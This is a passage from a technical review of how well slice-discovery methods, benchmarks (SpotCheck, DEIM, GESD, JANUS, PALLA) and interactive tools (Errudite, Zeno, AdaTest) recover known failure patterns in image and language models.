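3. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the method covers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

Suppose a slice has 100 pictures. A group of 60 pictures, 54 of them from the slice, belongs to the slice but does not cover it, though the group's precision-at-10 could still be perfect. If a second group contains another 36 pictures from the slice and only four others, the two groups together contain 90 of the slice's 100 pictures and cover it. Counting the groups together is reasonable because a person who saw "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" could work out that the model fails on zebras.

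The team also planted failures in models trained on photographs. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the models learned to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". On OpenImages, the models learned to tell birds from other animals, and each slice was one kind of bird. They lowered both 80% thresholds to 50% for COCO, and to 50% and 30% for OpenImages.

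| Method | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The COCO results are more informative about practical use. The best method still missed more than half the slices, even with much looser thresholds than in SpotCheck. PlaneSpot comes from the same team as the benchmark, so independent tests of it are especially useful.

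The false discovery rates are lower than a user should expect. Plumb and colleagues left out configurations in which a method covered no slices. In the others, they counted only the top-ranked groups needed to reach the method's discovery rate, which excluded false alarms further down the list. They could not calculate the rate for COCO, where the models probably had natural failures as well as the planted ones.

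### What makes a planted slice hard to find

In SpotCheck, when a model had more slices, methods covered a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. All methods except Spotlight also did worse on slices with more specific definitions, which contain fewer images.

These effects were harder to check on COCO because planting did not always work. Only 65 of 90 models learned all the intended failures, meaning that the share of objects they detected was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each slice than outside. Models with several planted slices were also less likely to learn specific ones, such as "elephants with people", so a simple comparison would have confused the effect of the number of slices with that of their specificity. Plumb and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments, one with only single-object slices and one with only a single slice per model.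 Both effects generally held. Domino's evaluation planted one failure at a time, so its results may be too optimistic for a model with several.

All the methods also had trouble with slices defined by whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from outside the tested model, were more sensitive than PlaneSpot and Spotlight to which features defined a slice. When the team replaced CLIP with the tested model's last layer, Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80. In Domino's own evaluation, CLIP had been much better than the last layer. The best embedding therefore depends on the images. CLIP's training data contained many photographs but probably few pictures like SpotCheck's.

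Small changes in settings had large effects on a separate set of 20 configurations that the team used for tuning:

| Method | Setting | Discovery rate at four values |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum size: 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
| Domino | Weight on labels and predictions (γ): 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| PlaneSpot | Weight on confidence (w): 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |

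The team could choose the best values because it knew where the slices were. A developer looking for unknown failures can't do this, so the main SpotCheck results show what well-tuned methods can achieve.

PlaneSpot found 57% of the slices at w = 0, where it ignores the model's confidence when forming clusters. This suggests that the planted failures were unusually easy to separate. Training on reversed labels teaches a model to treat the slice differently from other pictures of squares, so the slice is likely to form its own cluster in the model's last layer. Training on too few examples of a slice would not push the model to separate it in this way.

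Many misses occurred because the methods merged distinct failures. When PlaneSpot missed a slice, an average of 57% of the slice's pictures were in groups made up mostly of pictures from two or more planted slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other three methods. Plumb and colleagues examined ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases by eye, and in eight of them the slices were clearly separate on its two-dimensional map. In those cases, the clustering algorithm had joined groups that a person could tell apart. A developer who receives a merged group may see no common theme and dismiss two real failures.

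### Different benchmarks, different winners

Yu and colleagues tested four methods on 886 publicly available settings of the kind Eyuboglu and colleagues designed. PlaneSpot, the winner on SpotCheck, came last on all three kinds of slice:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

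The figures are precision-at-10. MCSD is Yu and colleagues' own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation, but they had less obvious reason to favour Domino over PlaneSpot. How the experimenters planted the failures may explain the reversal. PlaneSpot relies on the tested model's last layer, which works well when training has taught the model to treat the slice differently. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this layer worked poorly when the slice was rare or only partly mislabelled.

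Konforti and colleagues published another comparison in 2026 to test CB-SLICE, their method for concept bottleneck models. They used four datasets, each with two known error slices:

- Waterbirds: land birds on water and water birds on land.
- CelebA: men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup, in a model that predicts a person's sex.
- MetaShift: cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- MNIST-Sum: uncoloured pairs of 1s, when most such pairs in training were red, and rare pairs of 2s.

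The table gives precision-at-10 for models that first learned the concepts and then the classes. The last row, added here, gives the score expected from picking ten random errors from the slice's class, calculated from the paper's published group sizes and accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
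| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Random errors from the class | 0.59 | – | 0.61 | 0.66 |

CB-SLICE scored highest on every dataset except MetaShift, where it tied with GEORGE. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of its advantage comes from looking only at errors. In Waterbirds, the two slices made up 5% of the images but about 44% of the errors. The model misclassified about 28 land birds on water and only three on land, so almost any selection of misclassified land birds would have scored well.

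Most of the older methods scored below the random-error baseline on at least two of the three datasets where it can be calculated. This agrees with the strong results of the confusion matrix in Domino's evaluation. CB-SLICE beat the baseline on all three, so its clustering helps, but much less than a comparison with k-means suggests. Future comparisons should include a baseline of this kind.

### Why Spotlight's results vary so much

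Spotlight covered 79% of the slices in SpotCheck, but its precision-at-10 was between 0 and 0.25 in all 12 of Konforti and colleagues' tests, which used three models for each dataset. The difference in metrics is unlikely to explain this gap, because to cover a slice in SpotCheck, Spotlight had to return groups that were at least 80% correct and contained most of the slice. That is generally harder than getting ten examples right.

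Differences in the data explain some of the gap. In SpotCheck, almost every high-loss image belonged to a planted slice. In Waterbirds, more than half the errors were outside the two slices, so a high-loss region could easily lie outside them too. Spotlight also did badly on COCO, where photographs are more varied and models make more ordinary mistakes. But both concept models for MNIST-Sum got every image in the two slices wrong, and Spotlight still scored only 0.05.

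Tuning and slice size more likely explain that result. Plumb and colleagues used known slices to choose Spotlight's minimum size. On their tuning set, raising it from 2% to 4% nearly halved the discovery rate. Konforti and colleagues chose the number of groups by silhouette score, which gave Spotlight only two or three attempts to find two slices.

They also used the Spotlight code released with Domino, for which Eyuboglu and colleagues had set a minimum spotlight size of 2%. If that setting was unchanged, each spotlight on MNIST-Sum had a total weight of at least 75 images, while each true slice had 25. The OpenImages results fit this explanation, since each slice there had at least 1,000 of the 8,000 bird photographs and Spotlight did almost as well as PlaneSpot.

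Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss does not distinguish one kind of failure from another. That could make Spotlight mix several failures, but its groups seem to have barely concentrated the true slice at all. On MNIST-Sum, only about 1% of the images in its best-matching groups belonged to the true slice, compared with 0.7% of the whole dataset. Groups that included most of the data would produce similar figures. Running Spotlight on the same models with several minimum group sizes would show whether the settings caused the low scores. Until someone does this, the near-zero scores are weak evidence against the method itself.

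### Limits of planted failures

Planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Plumb and colleagues note that nobody is likely to mislabel every training example in a slice by accident. They tried two less extreme ways of planting failures in 50 SpotCheck configurations. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels in each slice produced all the intended failures in only five configurations, and flipping 50% did so in 36. Leaving the slices out of training never worked, because the models still classified pictures from those slices well. SpotCheck therefore cannot show how well methods find failures caused by missing training data, at least with pictures this simple.

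Even a successfully planted slice may not be the best description of the failure. A model trained on mislabelled photographs of elephants with people might fail only when the person is riding the elephant. If the dataset has no label for riding, a method that returns only the riding photographs could get a low score for being too narrow, although it describes the failure more accurately than the planted slice does. Yu and colleagues make the related criticism that benchmarks that define slices from existing labels miss any failure those labels do not describe.

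Researchers also disagree about whether a method should find the whole slice. Precision-at-10 does not measure coverage, since ten correct examples get a perfect score whether the slice has 20 members or 2,000. Konforti and colleagues defend measures that reward narrow, uniform groups, because a broad slice such as blond men may contain several distinct failures that need different remedies. Plumb and colleagues worry that narrow groups mislead people. In one published example, the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned only images of men, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the model was biased against men. Reporting both precision and coverage, and allowing several groups to cover one slice together, addresses most of both concerns.

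*GH-ESD* introduces GESD, a benchmark that uses real errors instead of planted ones. The team ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 images and collected the models' errors. Three computer-vision researchers defined 42 error slices from these, and annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to each. The team then replaced every wrong prediction outside these slices with the correct answer. On the detection tasks, the GH-ESD method had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative.

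The failures in GESD are more realistic than planted ones, but they are easier to find because all the other errors have been removed. In practice, a method has to pick out a pattern from many unrelated mistakes. The benchmark also contains only failures that experts recognised by looking at errors, so it cannot test whether a method would find failures they missed.

Most of the planted-failure experiments used small classifiers. Eyuboglu and colleagues, Plumb and colleagues, and Konforti and colleagues all relied mainly on ResNet-18, a design from 2016. Konforti and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with DenseNet-121, another old image classifier, and got similar results for CB-SLICE. These experiments provide little direct evidence about large models that answer open-ended questions about images, whose mistakes do not fit into a confusion matrix.

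The experiments also provide little evidence about very rare failures. Few of the planted slices made up less than about 0.5% of the data, and the methods already tended to do worse as slices became rarer or more specific.

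## Tests on text and language models whose failures are known

Researchers have run recovery tests on text as well as images, using failures they planted, invented or identified from existing labels. The tests show that language models have failure patterns a person can name, but automatic methods recover them unevenly. Most of the methods also need many errors to learn from, so the tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

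### What is different about text

A sentence can belong to many slices. The review "The room wasn't bad, but nobody answered the phone" contains a negation, contrasts two opinions and is about hotel service. An algorithm that puts each text in one group has to group this review by one of these characteristics, which may have nothing to do with the model's mistake.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, instead give each text a separate yes-or-no value for every slice. They trained classifiers to recognise known slices of Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and asked for labels on the comments the classifier was least sure about. A few hundred labels were enough for slices such as comments about women or Christians. Classifiers for slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", barely improved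 with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because the comments in these slices share fewer words. The experiment measured only how well a classifier recognises a slice, not whether a toxicity model fails on it.

A related problem is that embeddings tend to group questions by topic rather than by mistake, so in ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues added descriptions of the errors.

Free-form answers also need judging before anyone can look for patterns in the wrong ones. A classifier's answer can be compared with a label, but a person or another model has to check a mathematical argument, and the checker's mistakes look like failures of the model being tested. Testing the checker on artificial errors may not reveal its mistakes, because *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that leading judge models had trouble mainly with real human reasoning. Human errors also formed looser, less distinct clusters than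 language models' errors.

### The DEIM benchmark

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEIM, a benchmark that tests slice discovery on text classifiers. It covers nine datasets, with tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and toxicity. The team trained three language models of similar age, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on each dataset.

Hua and colleagues also proposed Edisa. Like Domino, it fits a mixture model to the embeddings and predictions, but it replaces the label with an error distance, the same quantity as the margin in InfEmbed. This lets Edisa separate confident mistakes from narrow ones. They found it much easier to tune than Domino.

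The "discover" part of DEIM tests whether a method can predict errors on new texts without seeing their labels. Edisa assigns each new text to a slice and flags it if the model did badly on that slice in the labelled data. The table shows the share of flagged texts that the model got wrong, averaged over the nine datasets. The last two columns show the same share for an equal number of texts picked by lowest confidence or at random.

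| Model | Edisa | Domino | Lowest confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Edisa did best, although its developers also designed the benchmark. Domino did no better than simply picking the least confident predictions.

These figures don't show how many errors the methods missed. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Edisa flagged 38 of 1,043 sentences, and BERT was wrong on 24 of them. BERT was wrong on about 22% of the full set, or 228 sentences, so Edisa caught only about one error in ten. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, Edisa caught about 13% of the errors.

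The "explain" part tests whether slices correspond to recognisable features. DEIM includes 38 features, such as negation, sentence length and the religion of people mentioned. In one test, Hua and colleagues took misclassified texts that shared a feature and added the same number of random texts. Edisa placed 59% of the target texts in error slices, compared with 54% for Domino. Precision was about 19% for both, which is hard to interpret because a method that returned the whole mixture should have had a precision of at least 50%.

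In a second test, on the original datasets, a feature counted as found if it was significantly more common inside some error slice than outside it. This standard is lenient because a feature tested on many slices will eventually pass by chance. Even so, on QNLI, a version of Edisa that used only embeddings found 12.5% of the features, while the full method found 50%. Hua and colleagues suggest that the embedding-only version tends to group sentences with similar meanings.

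### Whether DEIM's slices improved the models

Hua and colleagues tried three ways of using the slices: refusing to answer on flagged texts, reversing the predictions on them, and choosing new training examples from them.

Refusing to answer on flagged texts raised BERT's accuracy on the remaining texts by an average of 4 percentage points. Reversing the flagged yes-or-no predictions is riskier, because it helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Reversing them raised accuracy by about 1 point or less on the grammar, question-answering and sentiment tasks, but by 9.6 points on Jigsaw comments about gender and 11.7 points on those about race.

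The large gains are due more to the models than to Edisa. BERT was wrong on 43% of the gender comments, little better than chance, while ELECTRA was wrong on only 12%. Replacing BERT with ELECTRA would have helped far more than reversing BERT's answers. Reversing ELECTRA's flagged answers on the same comments lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points, because two-thirds of those answers had been right.

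In the training experiment, they first trained BERT on 1% of the QNLI training data, then repeatedly added examples that Edisa flagged. With between 3,000 and 10,000 training examples, this model was significantly more accurate than models trained on random or low-confidence examples. By 16,000 examples, the model trained on low-confidence examples was just as accurate. On this one dataset, training on the discovered slices therefore reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, but did not produce a better final model.

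DEIM covers only classification, and Edisa does not work directly on GPT-style models, which generate text. Edisa also assigns each text to a single slice, which Hua and colleagues acknowledge is too simple.

### Coverage and error ratio

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic methods could recover known failure patterns of language models. An earlier attempt to warn users about such patterns had not improved the users' accuracy, and the team wanted to know whether the patterns didn't exist or the methods had failed to find them.

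They used two measures to decide which groups of questions were worth warning people about:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 maths problems wrong.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing fractions | 24 | 36 | 12% | 0.67 |
| Word problems | 120 | 380 | 60% | 0.32 |

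Word problems account for more of the errors, but the model gets 76% of them right, so a warning about them would usually be unnecessary. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the questions wrong.

A fixed cutoff can select groups that are not error slices, because it does not require the model to do worse on the group than elsewhere. It can also miss serious failures in a strong model. If a model is wrong on 2% of all questions and 20% of one slice, the slice's error rate is ten times the average, but its error ratio is only 0.25. Stringham and colleagues accept that finding rare failures in accurate models may require a lower cutoff.

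They grouped questions by existing labels. MathCAMPS links each of its 4,900 school maths problems to one of 49 educational standards, and MMLU records the subject of each question. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one failure pattern, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which contained 37.6% of its errors. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo had two patterns among the health subjects, which contained 36.7% of its errors on those subjects. Every maths subject passed the cutoff, which shows that the model was bad at maths in general rather than at one part of it.

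### Recovering the patterns from errors

The team compared four methods and told each how many patterns to find. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in all of them.

- Direct gives GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 gives it samples of wrong and right answers and asks how they differ, then checks each proposed difference on further examples.
- IntegrAI, the method from the earlier attempt to warn users, clusters embeddings, describes each cluster and refines the description using similar questions outside the cluster.
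- Mapper graphs link overlapping clusters of embeddings. The method merges linked clusters while this increases coverage × error ratio, then describes the results.

Another model, o3-mini, scored how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The team then averaged the best matches' scores. On Direct's descriptions, o3-mini's scores agreed closely with a human judge's, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 or 0.84 depending on the weighting.

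| Model and test | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
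| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct, which uses simple prompting, averaged 3.6 and came closer than IntegrAI, the earlier embedding method, which averaged 2.9. But Mapper graphs, which also use embeddings, beat Direct on two of the six sets of errors on which both ran. Giving the methods the tested model's written reasoning as well as the questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. When it hurt, the descriptions tended to mention the number of steps in a problem instead of the mathematical concept.

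Stringham and colleagues consider descriptions that score 4 detailed enough to be useful, but say that those scoring 3 often omit something important. For example, one IntegrAI description that scored 3 against "abstract algebra" referred only to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". A method's scores also don't fall when it adds a wrong pattern to its list.

Some of the known patterns may not be real failures. The health patterns include virology, and many of MMLU's virology questions are faulty. No method scored 4 on virology, and a method that looks for what the questions have in common would not reveal a faulty answer key.

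All five tested models are now well out of date, so the results are better evidence about the discovery methods than about current models. A newer model would probably write better descriptions than GPT-4o did.

### Grouping questions by skill

Clustering does better when the embeddings represent something closer to the cause of failure. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each question requires, leaving out the question's particular content. It embeds these descriptions and applies k-means repeatedly to divide the questions into a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. EvalTree reports a skill if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both on that skill and on each of its sufficiently large subdivisions. This keeps it from reporting "algebra" when the tested model fails only at abstract algebra.

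To test EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues invented ten weaknesses for each of two benchmarks and generated artificial results in which an imaginary model did worse on the questions that matched those weaknesses. They then measured how well the questions covered by each method's list of weaknesses overlapped with those covered by the invented ones. At most list lengths, EvalTree beat the best scores of both the prompting method TextDiff and QualEval, which sorts questions into a single layer of skills.

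This seems to contradict Stringham and colleagues' result, but the prompting methods differed. Direct received every error, while TextDiff received random samples of errors and successes. Zeng and colleagues also defined the invented weaknesses as skills, which suits a method built around skills. Real failures may instead depend on wording or length, which a skill description would leave out.

### Confirming a difficulty built into the test

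Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote 160 questions that each asked for a project's code, hidden in a set of tables. They made half of the questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model was wrong on 65% of the harder questions and 7.5% of the others. In several errors, it stopped partway and returned an intermediate entry.

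Their procedure, JANUS, does not discover patterns but checks a list of proposed ones:

1. Measure the difference in error rate for each proposed property on half of the questions.
2. Shuffle the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce.
3. Recheck the properties that stand out on the other half, and report those that still show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

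JANUS confirmed six of the ten proposed properties, five of which involved the long lookups. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine found groups in the LongBench sample with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall, but such groups can arise by chance. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, one property had a 36-point difference in the first half of the data and a 5-point difference in the second.

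JANUS confirmed no patterns, which is weak evidence that the model had none. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be about 36 to 47 points to be confirmed in 80% of simulations. The simulated property was present in half the questions, so a difference in a rare slice would be even harder to confirm.

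### Short programs that catch errors

Some failures are predictable from the form of a question. While reading models' mistakes for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers noticed an error on a question that asked which of two events happened second. They generated more questions of this form, and three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed on over 85% of them, usually by naming the first event. Other models had no trouble with the same questions.

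In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from repeated mistakes. Their algorithm, PALLA, generates short Python programs called prefix filters, which check an answer as the model produces it and reject it once it contains a known mistake.

1. Collect sample answers from the model and use an automatic checker, such as a compiler, to find the invalid ones.
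2. Group the invalid answers by the checker's error message.
3. Have GPT-5.4-mini write filters that recognise the mistakes in each group.
4. Discard any filter that rejects too many valid answers.
5. Apply the filters, collect new samples and repeat, for three rounds in total.

The team tested five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were writing code in TypeScript and in MLIR (a language used inside compilers), designing drug-like molecules, and summarising workplace conversations without revealing private data. The table shows some of the results.

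| Task | Model | Errors caught by the top three filters | Errors caught by all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | 74.2% |
| MLIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 49.2% |
| Molecules | Gemma 3 12B | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.5% | 95.3% |
| TypeScript | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% | 71.3% |
| TypeScript | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 4.0% |

On MLIR, three of Qwen2.5 7B's 20 filters caught 51.7% of its errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 59%. One of them looked for three operators that do not exist in the language and caught about a third of the errors. The other 17 filters raised the total to only 74.2%, so the full set missed about a quarter of the errors. Some errors therefore cluster strongly but many do not, and the proportion varies widely between models and tasks.

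A filter can also miss a common mistake because it cannot detect the mistake early enough. In an additional test on database queries, Llama 3.1 8B often generated queries that used a column called "status", which did not exist. A filter that rejected "status" as soon as it appeared would also have blocked valid queries that used the real column "statusId".

Error patterns often differed between models. On MLIR, filters caught an average of 69% of errors by the model they came from, but 24% of errors by the other models. On the summaries, the gap was smaller, at 83% and 68%, because all the models tended to reveal people's names.

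When the filters were used to block bad output, the share of Qwen2.5 14B's MLIR programs that compiled rose from 27.5% to 71%. But a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. On TypeScript, the smallest model solved many more problems with the filters, while the others solved at most two more out of 50.

The method worked worst when errors were uncommon. About 95% of Gemma 3 12B's TypeScript answers compiled, which left Kim and colleagues only 25 invalid samples to learn from. The resulting filters caught 4% of the model's errors. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more samples from such models, but finding 25 errors takes about 500 samples at a 5% error rate and would take about 25,000 at 0.1%.

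## Interactive tools, and experiments with the people who use them

Automatic methods produce a list of groups or descriptions, some of which are wrong. Interactive tools let people investigate further, for example by checking whether the model also fails on similar examples or whether a small change to the input removes the error. Several teams have tested whether people find more failures with these tools, but fewer have checked whether the conclusions people draw about the model are true.

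### How interactive exploration works

Many tools start with a map. They reduce each example's embedding to two numbers, plot the examples as dots and colour the errors. Suppose a developer has a detector's results on 10,000 street photographs. A session might go as follows:

1. Select a patch of the map that contains many errors.
2. Look at the photographs in it, including the correct answers, and form a hypothesis, such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow".
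3. Use a filter or a text search to collect snowy stop signs from the rest of the data.
4. Compare the error rate on these with the rate on other stop signs.
5. Revise the hypothesis, perhaps to "signs partly covered by snow", and search again.

A slice discovery method usually runs once and stops at the second step. *VISLIX* (2025) combines automatic slice discovery with interactive exploration for object detectors. It clusters false alarms and missed objects, then uses nearby correct detections to estimate how serious each cluster is. It uses language models to explain individual errors and summarise the explanations for each cluster, and an expert explores the results and tests hypotheses.

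### What a flat map distorts

A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances in an embedding. At most three points can all be the same distance apart on a flat surface, compared with 101 in a 100-dimensional embedding. If a map places four equally distant examples at the corners of a square, diagonally opposite examples look 41% further apart than adjacent ones.

A map can also hide the characteristic that explains a model's errors. Suppose an embedding has one number for day or night, one for snow and one for graffiti on the sign. The graffiti number varies least and is uncorrelated with the other two, so a two-dimensional PCA map leaves it out and places signs with graffiti among clean ones. If the detector misses only the signs with graffiti, its errors will be scattered across the map.

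On maps made with UMAP or the similar technique t-SNE, the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little, and one continuous group can appear as several separate clusters.

Colour causes a separate problem, because people notice the number of errors more than the error rate. A region with 40 errors in 1,000 photographs looks worse than one with 10 errors in 20. Calculating the error rate of a selected region avoids this mistake. Checking an example's nearest neighbours in the full embedding shows whether it is in the right place on the map.

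### Exact queries and edited inputs

Maps help people notice a group of examples, but another person needs a definition to find the same group. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed ten papers that analysed errors by hand. Each covered 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Their tool, also called Errudite, replaces hand-sorting with a query language for text. A user can write "longer than 20 words" instead of "long", and the query selects every matching example, whether or not the model got it right.

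They used it to examine BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. A common belief was that "distractors" mislead it. Asked who wrote a theme tune, for example, it might pick another person named in the passage. A query found 192 such errors, 5.7% of the total, which seems to support the belief. Adding the correct answers gives a different impression:

| Questions | Exactly right |
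|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is a named entity, such as a person or date | 80% |
| The passage also contains another entity of that type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of the right type | 88% |

BiDAF was hardly worse when a distractor was present, though the comparison would be cleaner if the 80% figure excluded questions with distractors. The last row is less informative. Every correct answer is of the right type, so removing answers of the wrong type removes only errors and must raise accuracy.

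Errudite can also edit inputs by rule. When Wu and colleagues replaced the distractor in each of the 192 errors with a meaningless symbol, the model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 29%. In the other 23%, it selected the symbol that had replaced the distractor. They conclude that distractors cause many of these errors. But deleting any wrong answer pushes a model towards its next choice, so making the same edit on other types of error would show whether the effect is specific to distractors.

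Ten people with experience of such models then tried to reproduce two error categories from BiDAF's original paper. On average, they rated the accuracy of their versions of "imprecise answer boundaries" 4.8 out of 5, yet those versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One person allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. This is good evidence that experts can interpret a category very differently when it is described only in words. The study provides weaker evidence that Errudite helps people find more failures, because it had no comparison group.

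### Keeping track of known slices

A precise slice can also serve as a test for later versions of a model. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine-learning practitioners about how they check their models. Eleven made up their own inputs to look for failures, and ten built test sets for failures they suspected. Only two were exploring automatic error discovery. Updates could also introduce new failures. One team switched speech-recognition suppliers because Google's service, after an update, no longer transcribed filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed.

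Zeno is a tool that works with many kinds of data and models. Programmers supply short functions that calculate outputs and attributes, and their colleagues can then create slices and tests without writing code. In one example, a user notices that a classifier does worse on dogs with pointy ears and adds a test requiring more than 70% accuracy on them.

Such tests need enough examples. If the model's true accuracy on these dogs is 75%, a test with 20 pictures will fail 38% of the time. One practitioner said that as the team's test set grew, a limit of fewer than five failures made progress very hard.

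In four case studies, practitioners using Zeno reproduced earlier manual analyses and found new failures in their own models. The studies show that Zeno can be useful in real work, but they don't show how it compares with the methods the practitioners would otherwise have used.

### Letting a language model write the tests

Errudite and Zeno mainly search existing data. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which instead creates new examples. A language model writes many tests quickly, and a person decides which are valid.

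1. The user chooses a topic and provides a few tests, such as neutral statements about immigration that a sentiment classifier should not call negative.
2. GPT-3 receives about seven tests and writes many similar ones.
3. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how strongly they fail.
4. The user reads the top few, rejects invalid ones and sorts the rest into topics.
5. The accepted tests, especially the strongest failures, become examples for the next round.

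The search can start from tests that pass and reach a failure. One user started with "This is not good", which the classifier gave zero probability of being positive. Later suggestions about pizza and escargot got probabilities of 0.28 and 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" got 0.94.

Ten experts tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2 with both AdaTest and CheckList, spending eight minutes on each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The commercial classifier had failed only 4% and 0% of CheckList's original tests on two of the topics, yet the experts found many failures on them. This supports the earlier warning that passing a set of templates is weak evidence of good behaviour.

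The gain from using AdaTest instead of a manual tool was about tenfold for 24 people without technical training, who looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system labeled toxic. They always used the manual tool before AdaTest, so practice may explain some of the gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate at most a factor of 2.5.

Half of these participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Raters judged statements written for their own side, and were about twice as likely to say they might post one if its author shared their politics. A developer testing on behalf of another group may therefore collect failures that the group's members would rarely encounter.

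Failures per minute measure how productive a search is, not how often the model fails. If a model gets five of 100 generated sentences wrong and AdaTest ranks those five first, a user who reads just the top five sees only failures. The count excluded near-duplicates, but many of the failures may still be variations on one problem.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, an extension of AdaTest that gives people more help organising their findings and forming hypotheses. Participants used it to examine GPT-3 and Microsoft's sentiment service and found failures on 26 topics, though it is hard to tell from that count how many they missed.

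A newer problem is that AI agents' transcripts can be too long for a developer to read more than a few in full. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, uses language models to summarise the transcripts and to search them for behaviour the user describes, such as an agent giving up after a failed command. Finding 30 such transcripts does not show that failed commands cause agents to give up, so the developer also has to check how often agents gave up when no command had failed. The developer also has to read some transcripts the search did not return, in case it missed similar ones.

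### Searching billions of images

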